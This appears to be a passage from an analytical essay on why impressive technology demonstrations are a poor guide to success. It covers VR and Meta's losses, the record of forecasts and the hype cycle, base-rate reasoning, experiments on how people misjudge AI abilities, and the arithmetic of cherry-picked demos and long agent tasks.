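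The decline continued in 2026, and here too the trackers disagree about its size.

- Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) put virtual-reality shipments in the second quarter 18% below the year before, partly because Meta had raised prices as memory chips became expensive.
- For the same quarter, IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) showed falls of 22.3% for mixed-reality headsets and 37.6% for purely virtual ones.
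- Omdia reported that shipments of all headsets and display glasses fell 38.7% in the first half, to 1.9 million, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. Glasses made up 25.8% of that total, against 10.2% a year earlier, which means that headsets alone fell by about half.

In June, Omdia had forecast that 6.2 million headsets and display glasses would ship in the full year, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026). To reach that total, manufacturers would have to ship 4.3 million in the second half, more than they shipped in the second half of 2025.

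### The metaverse and Reality Labs

The third wave was mostly the project of Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg renamed Meta in October 2021. The new name came from the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which he expected people to work, play and meet. The centrepiece was Horizon Worlds, a virtual social network. According to Vanian, in *Meta’s VR layoffs, studio closures underscore Zuckerberg’s massive pivot to AI*, it has never drawn more than a couple of hundred thousand users a month. Roblox, a platform of virtual worlds popular with children, claims more than 150 million a day, mostly without headsets.

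Vanian reported in January 2026 that Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, had lost more than $70 billion since late 2020. It lost about $19 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $4.13 billion on sales of $443 million, according to a summary of Meta's results, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Meta's total revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, which would take the total since late 2020 past $100 billion.

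These losses mainly measure how much Zuckerberg chose to spend, and they include research on glasses and on products that don't exist yet. How little use the money bought is better evidence about virtual reality. Few technologies have had a backer willing to spend a decade selling hardware cheaply and paying studios to make games, so a shortage of investment is an unconvincing explanation for the low use.

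Meta has since cut back. In January 2026 it began laying off more than 1,000 people, about a tenth of its Reality Labs division, and closed three game studios. It stopped adding content to Supernatural, a fitness app it had bought for $400 million, and has been steering Horizon Worlds towards phones. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that virtual reality was "growing less quickly than we hoped", though the market had just shrunk by two-fifths. In October Meta said it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026) reports that Apple, Samsung and Huawei have also delayed or scaled back headsets in favour of lighter glasses.

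### Trying a headset and owning one

Many people are delighted by five minutes of virtual reality, but many who buy a headset stop using it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, citing people familiar with the matter, that more than half of Meta's Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase. The exact share is uncertain because Meta does not publish such figures, and developers told Vanian they couldn't get usage data even for Horizon Worlds.

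Virtual reality suits demonstrations unusually well because its effect is immediate. A newcomer looks over the edge of a virtual skyscraper and feels real fear, which no review can convey. At a demonstration, somebody else has charged the headset, cleared the floor and chosen the best five minutes of software. At home the owner has to do all this, and the skyscraper is less frightening the tenth time. A demonstration shows people how strong the experience is, but sustained use depends on how often they want it. Consumer researchers have found a similar gap in experiments on features that appeal to people before use.

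A virtual reality headset also shuts out the room, which makes it exciting but hard to fit into an evening. The wearer can't watch a child or spend time with anyone on the sofa, so they have to give up something else to use it. Virtual worlds need other users too, and owners soon notice a problem that is easy to miss at a demonstration, which is that their friends don't have headsets.

This may explain why Counterpoint found that demand from companies and governments held up while consumers drifted away. A firm that trains staff in virtual reality has someone to prepare the headset and plans sessions with a fixed end, and many trainees need only a few sessions. The firm can therefore reproduce the conditions of the demonstration. The business market isn't necessarily large, though, and Meta is ending a service that helped companies manage their headsets.

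### Failing and arriving too early

Supporters of a failed product often say that it arrived too early. This is sometimes true, and it means that people wanted what the product offered, but something necessary was missing, and the product would succeed once that became available. A product fails outright if people still don't want it when nothing necessary is missing. 3D television looks like an outright failure, because sharper screens fixed its picture and owners still didn't wear the glasses.

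It is harder to judge whether Glass was too early. Several missing pieces did arrive after 2015, including AI assistants that can answer spoken questions about what the camera sees, and a partner that knew how to make and sell glasses. Glass was therefore too early as a computer worn on the face, but it is still unproven that this was also true of its small screen in the corner of the eye. Shipments of AI glasses with displays rose 449% in a year, but from a very low base, and they remain about 4% of the market. Meta says that American demand for its $799 display glasses has been strong enough to delay their release elsewhere, though it also said that stocks were limited. Google plans to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026.

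The excuse that a product came too early has become less convincing for virtual reality with each generation of headsets. In the 1990s the graphics were crude and the helmets heavy. In 2016 a good headset cost about $600 and needed a cable to an expensive computer. By late 2020 Meta was selling a wireless one for $299, and after a few good years sales fell anyway. Lighter devices might still change this, and Omdia expects sales of display glasses that plug into a phone or computer to reach 3.8 million a year by 2030. But the excuse is empty if it can be applied to any failed product. Anyone who makes this claim should say in advance what the technology still lacks, and give up the claim if that problem is solved and people still don't buy it.

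### What three histories can establish

Case histories are good for finding mechanisms because they follow events closely enough to show one thing causing another. For example, the developers who left Glass told Reuters why they were leaving, which a sales chart could not have shown. A mechanism found in one case can be looked for in the next, but it may not apply there.

3D television, Glass and virtual reality don't show how often dazzling products fail, because they are famous partly for having flopped. The same faults also turn up in successful products. The first iPhone cost $499 or more in 2007, had no app store and made people type on glass, and a critic could have argued persuasively that it would fail. To learn how much a dazzling launch should raise or lower expectations, someone would have to count the successes and failures across a whole class of such launches.

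## How often dazzling technologies fail: the record of forecasts

A list of failures alone doesn't show how often innovations fail. *Understanding Unsuccessful Innovation*, a 2021 working paper from the US National Science Foundation's statistics agency and the research institute SRI International, covers 19 products and business processes launched since 2000, chosen because they had disappointed the companies behind them. It relies mostly on press reports and gives each case one main cause.

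| Main cause of failure | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No market demand | 8 | 3D television, Google Glass, the Segway scooter |
| Poor performance | 6 | Windows Vista, Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone |
| Missing complements | 3 | Google Wallet, Nintendo's Wii U |
| Poorly defended position (buyers came, but the inventor couldn't keep the market) | 1 | Hoverboards |
| Regulation | 1 | Sony BMG's copy-protection software |

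The list of 19 failures would look the same whether they came from 25 launches or 25,000, so it can't show how often products fail. Studying only failures, which statisticians call selecting on the outcome, also makes the findings about causes unreliable. Eight of the products lacked buyers, but many successful products may also have started with no evidence of demand. Without counting those, an investor can't tell how worrying a lack of early demand is. The researchers say their percentages apply only to these 19 cases.

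The causes are also less distinct than the table suggests. Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, sedated hospital patients for about $150 a procedure, when an anaesthesiologist cost $600 to $2,000. To get the support of the regulator and the anaesthesiologists' professional society, the company agreed to limit it to endoscopies, which left hospitals little reason to use it. The researchers put Sedasys under "no market demand", but they could reasonably have put it under regulation, which would have doubled the count in that row.

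Two of the cases show how much a demonstration can reveal when it goes badly for the maker. At the 2018 Consumer Electronics Show, Laundroid, a $16,000 wardrobe that used AI to fold clothes, couldn't fold socks, struggled with T-shirts and jammed until technicians cleared it. Juicero, a start-up that had raised $120 million, sold a $700 machine for squeezing juice out of its own packets. Demand collapsed after a news site posted a video of someone squeezing a packet by hand and getting about as much juice in less time.

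### Checking old forecasts

Starting from predictions made before anyone knew the result avoids part of the problem. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College in New York, did this for his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. He went back to dozens of studies, including Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000* (1967), forecasts in *Business Week* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and companies' own research, and compared their predictions with what had happened since. Only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Most of the others were far off. A 1972 forecast, for example, predicted that Goodyear's moving pavements would become a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

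Schnaars's account of AT&T's picture telephone, reproduced in *quote dump for megamistakes*, closely resembles the story of 3D television. AT&T showed the device at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and it awed visitors. The chemical company Union Carbide tried it and loved it because it cut down on visits between offices. Forecasters expected 100,000 picture telephones by 1975, and a 1969 study for AT&T by the Institute for the Future expected 3 million by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. When customers had to pay for the picture, they decided to do without it. Schnaars thought the price was only part of the trouble. The ordinary telephone was good enough for most calls, and people who really needed to meet still wanted to do so in person. The visitors' delight at the fair couldn't have revealed this, because they never had to choose between an ordinary call and a much more expensive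 one.

The 20% needs caution because magazines and corporate planners tend to publish forecasts about things they expect to grow, so a collection of such forecasts will contain many overestimates and few underestimates. An inaccurate forecast also doesn't mean the technology failed. In 1968 one executive predicted that sales of fax machines would reach 500,000 units within a few years, when businesses were using only 4,000 for correspondence. The fax did become a success, but sales didn't approach 300,000 until 1987, after prices had fallen and the machines had become much faster.

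Forecasters do much better on easier questions. Schnaars and Mohr (1988) checked *Business Week*'s annual industry outlooks, starting with the 1978 survey, and found that 80% correctly predicted the general direction an industry would take in the coming year. These industries already existed, and forecasters only had to predict their direction. For a dazzling new product, they have to predict the size of a market that doesn't exist yet, often a decade in advance.

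Overoptimistic forecasts continued after the period Schnaars studied. Jeffrey Funk's *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2001 National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk put the 2019 market for its most-hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, at far less than $5 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the forecast covered all of nanotechnology and Funk's figure covers only two materials.

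### How long successes take to start

In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Golder and Tellis studied sales of new kinds of household durables rather than predictions. They looked for each product's take-off, the year when its sales suddenly jump. The jump averaged more than 400%. Because a big percentage rise means little when sales are tiny, they set a growth threshold that was higher for products with smaller sales. They counted the first year a product crossed the threshold as its take-off, and this rule identified the take-off correctly in over 90% of their categories.

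They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. The 16 categories introduced after the Second World War took off, on average, six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its original level and only 1.7% of households had bought the product. Categories introduced before the war took an average of 18 years to take off. The model could predict take-off from the moment of launch with an expected average error of 1.9 years.

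These figures are a reason not to write off a product after two slow years, but they don't give a failure rate. Golder and Tellis studied mostly products that succeeded, so their figures show how long successful products took to catch on but very little about how many products never do. They also concede that price may be a result of sales as well as a cause, so it is risky to conclude that cutting the price will start a take-off. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* argues instead, from American innovations over 150 years, that early versions are primitive and that sales take off when new firms enter and quality improves, whether or not prices drop.

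A take-off is no guarantee of lasting success either. Worldwide shipments of 3D sets rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2011.

### The hype cycle

When a technology disappoints, its supporters often appeal to the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner has published for emerging technologies every year since 1995. On the curve, expectations rise sharply after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts decide where on the curve to place each technology. Gartner says the charts show how a technology will evolve over time, so they are forecasts, and clients use them that way.

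Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst behind the curve, argued in the NZ Herald that almost any major technology that caught on in the past century went through something similar, because a technology can reach a magazine cover in months while a good product can take decades. If a technology truly holds promise, Fenn said, engineers keep working on it after the press loses interest, and it eventually returns. The mechanism is plausible, but this evidence has the opposite bias to the 19 failures, because it includes only technologies that caught on. "Truly holds promise" is also hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology which never came back had no real promise. When asked about virtual reality, which was then making a comeback, Fenn couldn't say whether it was on the slope or starting a second cycle.

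Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, acknowledged that Gartner's hype cycle was "not specifically based on data" but thought its placements often matched the views of other well-informed observers. This agreement gives the placements some support, though the observers could all be wrong.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed the hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Some entries on the 1995 chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become so common that people no longer noticed them. Emergent computing had vanished from public view, and speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades longer to mature. Mullany concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the survivors and unconsciously remember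 their own predictions as better than they were.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They still thought hype was worth studying, and suggested looking for the pattern within existing models of how products grow and decline.

In 2024, The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which followed breakthrough technologies through decades of Gartner's charts. It estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement to despair to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered.

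That fifth is not a success rate, because it leaves out technologies such as cloud computing and social media, which became widespread without a bust. If six in ten technologies that enter the trough never leave it, four in ten do, which is twice the 20% that people tend to remember. These figures depend on Gartner's choice of technologies and its judgement of the mood around them, which Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania described to The Economist as "vibe-based data". A technology may also leave a chart because Gartner renamed it or lost interest.

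### What experts underrated

The best-known story of experts guessing too low is about mobile phones. In about 1980, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect around 900,000 users by 2000, but the United States alone ended up with more than 100 million. Accounts disagree about whether the forecast covered the United States or the whole world. It was far too low either way, but better-documented forecasts are safer to rely on for details.

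Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, reviewed what people published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964 to see whether experts had failed to foresee the revolution. They found that this was true only before 1950. After that, expectations soared, and so did sales. In 1962 the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s, which was only a little early. *Megamistakes* treats computing as the one industry where dazzling forecasts kept coming true. Schnaars attributed this to change that was very fast but went consistently in one direction. Costs fell and performance rose for decades, and each improvement opened a larger market. In other industries the direction kept shifting, which caught firms off guard.

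Schnaars himself made the opposite error. In 1984 most analysts expected fast growth for the computerphone, a desk telephone combined with a personal computer, but within a year a retailer complained that customers saw it as an expensive PC with a phone on it. Schnaars counted it as a failure, along with videotex, an early way of reading databases and managing a bank account on a screen, and the picture telephone, which he called "awesome and amusing but essentially unwanted". All three ideas are now part of ordinary life through smartphones, video calls and the web. He was right about the products on sale in 1989, but his explanation for the picture telephone's failure, that people had little need to see each other on a call, held only while video calls were expensive.

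Funk's 2019 essay has held up only in part, for the same reason. Its warnings about start-up losses and ride-sharing were fair, but Funk also thought expectations for solar cells were higher than the economics justified and saw AI as part of the same speculative bubble as blockchain. Five years later, The Economist cited solar power as an example of steady growth without a bust.

Studies of old forecasts are bad at catching technologies that experts overlooked, because a technology nobody forecast leaves nothing to check. Gartner's charts have the same problem, since smartphones first appeared on them in 2006, already on the "slope of enlightenment." The share of forecasts that were too high is therefore better known than the share of important technologies that experts missed.

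### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 20% of heavily promoted launches succeed. This is the base rate, or how often an outcome occurs across similar cases. Suppose also that 90% of the successes have an impressive demonstration, as do 60% of the failures, because companies rarely stage a dull one, and that 80% of the successes show lasting use, compared with 10% of the failures. All these numbers are illustrative, and the 20% resembles Schnaars's figure only by coincidence.

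| Out of 100 launches | Winners (20) | Losers (80) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive demonstration | 18 | 48 | 18 of 66, or 27% |
| Lasting use | 16 | 8 | 16 of 24, or 67% |

How much a sign raises a technology's chance of success depends on how much more common it is among winners than among losers. An impressive demonstration is only one and a half times as common among winners, because so many losers have one too, so it raises the chance from 20% to 27%. Lasting use is eight times as common among winners and raises the chance from 20% to 67%.

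An observer learns more from a poor demonstration than from a good one here. Only 2 of the 20 winners have a poor one, against 32 of the 80 losers, so the chance of success after a poor demonstration drops to about 6%. Spectators at the Laundroid stand had reason to be pessimistic. Evidence of lasting use takes time to appear, and an investor who waits for it may have to pay much more for the shares.

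### Gadget or general-purpose technology?

The calculation depends heavily on the base rate, which depends on what counts as a similar case. One reason to class AI with consumer gadgets is that companies sell it through high-profile launches and add it to phones and software whether or not buyers asked for it. AI has also disappointed before. The chatbot ELIZA caused excitement in the 1960s, but funding and interest dried up in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. When The Economist advised readers in 2024 to expect "easy come, easy go", only 5.1% of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year. That advice looks too pessimistic now that hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, though weekly use alone doesn't show that a technology has succeeded, since many people used their 3D sets every week as ordinary televisions.

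One argument for classing AI with electricity and computers is its range. The same model can write code, summarise a contract and answer a customer, whereas the 3D feature on a television did only one thing. AI also meets the condition Schnaars gave for the industry where bold forecasts came true, which is that its capability has kept improving. Agents, for example, can finish longer and longer coding tasks.

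But the class of general-purpose technologies, like the list of 19 failures, was chosen by outcome, in this case success. Economists put electricity and the computer in it after those technologies had transformed many industries. In 2001 nanotechnology had a trillion-dollar forecast and promised uses almost everywhere, so it would have seemed to belong, but hardly anyone would include it today. A class that drops its failures will always have an excellent success rate, so it can't be used to show that AI will succeed.

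A fairer reference class would use only features observable beforehand, such as whether several industries already pay for the technology and whether its cost and performance have improved steadily for some years. Carbon nanotubes probably would not have qualified. AI's underlying models do, but a particular AI gadget, such as a talking pendant, still belongs with other gadgets. Nobody has counted how often technologies in this class succeed, though the figure would be useful.

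Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of them do. Someone who starts from that 50% would raise their estimate of success to 60% after an impressive demonstration, while someone who starts from the gadgets' 20% would raise theirs to 27% after the same demonstration. Both could be reasoning correctly. Evidence of lasting use would bring their estimates closer together, at 89% and 67%.

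## Experiments on how people judge from what they are shown

To reason like this, an observer has to start from a base rate and adjust it by the right amount. People watching a launch rarely know a base rate, so they have to judge from what they see on stage. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on such judgements since the 1970s, first with words and gadgets and more recently with AI.

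### What comes easily to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This usually works, because people recall common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something is easy to recall for another reason.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place was twice as common. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask". Offering money for accuracy made no difference. The Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment with about 2,900 people and found the same bias, according to FORRT's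 *Availability*, a record of attempts to replicate the study.

Another of their experiments is closer to a product launch. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

Famous launches could distort judgements about technology in the same way, though Tversky and Kahneman didn't test this and the error could go in either direction. Someone who remembers the iPhone may think most dazzling launches succeed, while someone who remembers Google Glass may think most of them flop. The effect of a single demonstration is easier to predict. The audience will probably overestimate how often the technology works, because they can't recall failed attempts that the presenter left out.

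The paper's ten experiments deal with frequencies, such as the number of names on a list. Whether one technology will succeed is a single event, and Tversky and Kahneman discussed single events separately. They also noted that people judge frequencies quite accurately after seeing something happen many times, so a daily user of a product should be less easily misled than a spectator.

Tversky and Kahneman's work may also help explain why people underrate technologies that improve quickly. They gave Israeli secondary-school pupils five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median guess was 512. Other pupils saw the same numbers in descending order, and their median guess was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. They thought the pupils had worked out the first few steps and extrapolated from them, which gives little idea of where an accelerating process ends. Forecasting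 a market isn't mental arithmetic, but the consultants who reportedly expected 900,000 mobile phones were also judging from an early stage of growth.

### Before and after use

People also want different things from a product once they have used it. In 2005 Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, marketing researchers at the University of Maryland, published experiments on what they called feature fatigue. In one, participants at first leaned towards a digital video player with 21 features over one with seven, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*. Entrepreneur's *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want* reports that after Rust had college students use video and music devices, even the most technically skilled preferred the simplest ones, which surprised him.

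Thompson and colleagues attributed this to people caring more about capability, and less about usability, before they use a product than after. They also built a mathematical model of a firm deciding how many features to include. In the model, the number that attracts the most first-time buyers is too high to keep them satisfied, so a firm that judges itself by launch sales will tend to include too many features. A firm that cares more about future sales should include fewer.

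The participants were students who tried small gadgets in a laboratory and did not live with them for months. The results also fit some of the famous failures better than others. A virtual-reality headset takes effort every time it is used, whereas the owner of a 3D television could ignore the 3D and lose nothing. AI chatbots are another doubtful case, since a plain text box hides their features instead of cluttering the product with them.

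Rust advised consumers to try a product and compare several before buying, according to the Smith School of Business's *World Class Faculty & Research* (2006). A useful trial has to include the chores that a shop or presenter normally handles. Even after long use, people can be wrong about what a tool does for them, as software developers were when they misjudged how much AI was speeding up their work.

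### From one answer to the next

People who have seen an AI answer one question have to guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the human generalisation function. In their online survey, people first estimated the chance that an unnamed AI model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

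For most pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs where it would and concentrated on those. The program's predictions suggest that people generalise between skills that seem related, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, wouldn't affect their confidence in the AI's arithmetic. The predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

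Generalising like this can make a stronger system less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two systems that are perfect at arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, and its users soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so it never makes a mistake. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of problem. If they give it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong. It still produces more right answers than the weaker system, so whether its users are worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does.

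To test this on real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched what each model could do. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the AI answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, from 0 to 1, and α is how much heavier a wrong answer weighs than a right one. Using the AI is worthwhile when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). If mistakes weigh the same as successes, that threshold is 50%, and if they weigh 99 times as much it is 99%.

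At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, had the best score (0.569) and the small model Alpaca had the worst (0.466). GPT-4 still led at 90%, but at 99% Alpaca came first (0.392) and GPT-4 last (0.379). Vafa and colleagues concluded that the largest models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes are serious.

The evidence for the reversal is thin. The gap is 0.013, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the confidence figures are the program's predictions of what people would think. The researchers also divided each model's score by the highest score that model could have reached, so GPT-4's lower error rate did not raise its score. At the 99% threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt an answer that turns out to be wrong. That doubt was under 40% for every model, so people would have been more than 60% confident,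 on average, in wrong answers from strong and weak models alike. That seems a more serious problem than the small difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca, although people in the survey saw only one answer before judging and regular users see many.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide to AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace much of this misplaced confidence to "human projection," the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI.

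The assumption comes from a sound way of judging people. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 10% right. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely as the strong one to get an easy sum wrong, but only about twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. The strong pupil is six times as likely to get a hard sum right. A teacher learns almost nothing from a correct answer to an easy sum, since both pupils usually get those right. Teachers can reason like this because people's skills are correlated. Most pupils find the same sums hard, so one surprising answer is a good clue to the rest.

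AI's skills need not go together in this way. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults they recruited online. But it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard, which none of the human test-takers did. If a system fails equally often at every level of difficulty, its mistakes on easy problems are no more alarming than its mistakes on hard ones.

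Newer models do much better on school mathematics, but their abilities remain uneven, so projection can still mislead people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Too much trust and too little

Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people for accurate predictions of how ChatGPT would do on the mathematics problems. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, but its true success rate was around 80% on both.

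Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and could revise a prediction about another. A success raised their confidence more if people found the first problem hard, and a failure lowered it more if people found the first problem easy. Difficulty mattered more for successes. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest lowered it about five points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

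To see whether experience would correct such beliefs, Dreyfuss and Raux had other participants assign 60 problems, half easy for people and half hard, to either a person or an AI. Participants saw whether each choice succeeded. The AI got 66% of each kind right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

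| Final choice | Easy problems right | Hard problems right | Expected total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Among participants who were shown the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 55% made the best choice and 34% gave the AI everything. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make giving the AI everything tempting, so 34% isn't an estimate of how common this mistake is elsewhere. It led to 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20 than the best choice, while refusing the AI altogether would have led to 4.3 fewer.

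In their mathematical model, a firm can keep refusing to use AI because it never sees results that might change its mind. A firm that tries AI on one kind of task and is impressed concludes that AI is better in general and gives it the remaining tasks too. If the technology keeps improving, a firm that thinks this way adopts it later than it should and then uses it for too much.

Odd mistakes also put people off outside the laboratory. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it fails it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges, three helpful and two useless. One group saw understandable misunderstandings, where a parent who asked which car seat to buy might, for instance, get advice on where to install one. The other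 group saw stranger ones, where the same question might get advice on brands of baby food.

Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless, but participants' confidence in the chatbot, Dewey, fell 80% more after the strange ones. Of the participants who saw the strange answers, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% had used it, compared with 3.3% of the other group, though those are only about six and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were good, so the strange mistakes put off people it could have helped.

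Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is irrational. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI works needs a starting point, and judging each task separately would take far longer.

### What helped people judge better

Making the AI look less like a person helped. Some participants in the 60-problem experiment dealt with a nameless "black box" instead of Morgan, though most AI companies present their chatbots more like Morgan. Only 15% of the black-box group gave it everything, and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box reduced over-adoption but did not lead to more of the best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems people find hard. They told the later sample that one kind was grade-school level and the other high-school level. The black-box label also made people expect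 less of the AI from the start, but the fall in over-adoption remained when the researchers allowed for this.

Showing people the failures as well as the successes also has some effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

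People bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five, a fall of only six cents. Someone who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool's record to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20. People's dislike of risk and doubts about their own prompts could explain part of the difference.

Participants bid about a cent less when the tool failed on easy diagrams than when it failed on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. This limits how far projection can explain people's behaviour, though the researchers planned their sample to detect a gap of about five cents and could have missed a smaller one. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can rely on a tool with abilities very unlike a human's as long as they can tell what it is good at, as they do with calculators. Their tool's mistakes followed a simple pattern, and participants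 saw a summary of its record before bidding.

Easy mistakes did lower participants' general opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard ones. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, five easy mistakes also led to clearly lower bids than five hard ones. Every group saw at least one failure in ten attempts, so the experiment can't show how much higher bids would have been after a demonstration without failures.

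## What one success proves: the arithmetic of a demonstration

A presenter can easily put on a demonstration without failures, even with a system that usually fails. Suppose the system succeeds 30% of the time and the presenter keeps trying until something works. Each try has a 70% chance of failing, so the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%. The presenter therefore has a 97% chance of getting at least one good take. If *p* is the success rate and *k* the number of tries, the chance of at least one success is

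1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Given ten tries, a system that works 30% of the time is almost as likely to produce a good clip as one that works 90% of the time, so the clip barely helps a viewer tell them apart. If each had a single try, live on stage, the better system would be three times as likely to succeed. Even an unedited, unstaged video can mislead if its makers leave out the other takes.

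The formula assumes that each try is independent. That isn't true of an agent like the first of Narayanan's two, which always fails on the same tasks, so retrying them doesn't help. But the presenter can try different tasks. If the agent can do 30% of them, ten tasks picked at random have a 97% chance of including one it can do. A viewer who repeats that task will succeed too, and may be surprised when the agent fails at seven in ten of their own tasks.

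Even when a demonstration isn't selected from several attempts, one success shows little about how often a system works. A system that works 5% of the time will pass a single live test one time in 20, so at 95% confidence one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in a row rule out rates below about 74%. An observer needs to see about 300 in a row, with no failures left out, to be confident that a system works at least 99% of the time.

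### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of 20-step tasks, it needs to get about 99.5% of steps right, which means making about one mistake in 200 steps instead of one in 20.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that any one of them ruins the task and that nobody corrects them. Mistakes that cluster ruin fewer tasks. An agent that does 95% of tasks perfectly and gets every step wrong in the rest also averages 95% per step, but it finishes 95% of its tasks.

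Fixing mistakes also makes a large difference. If the agent makes a mistake at one step in 20 but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, only one step in 200 stays wrong, and it finishes 90% of its 20-step tasks.

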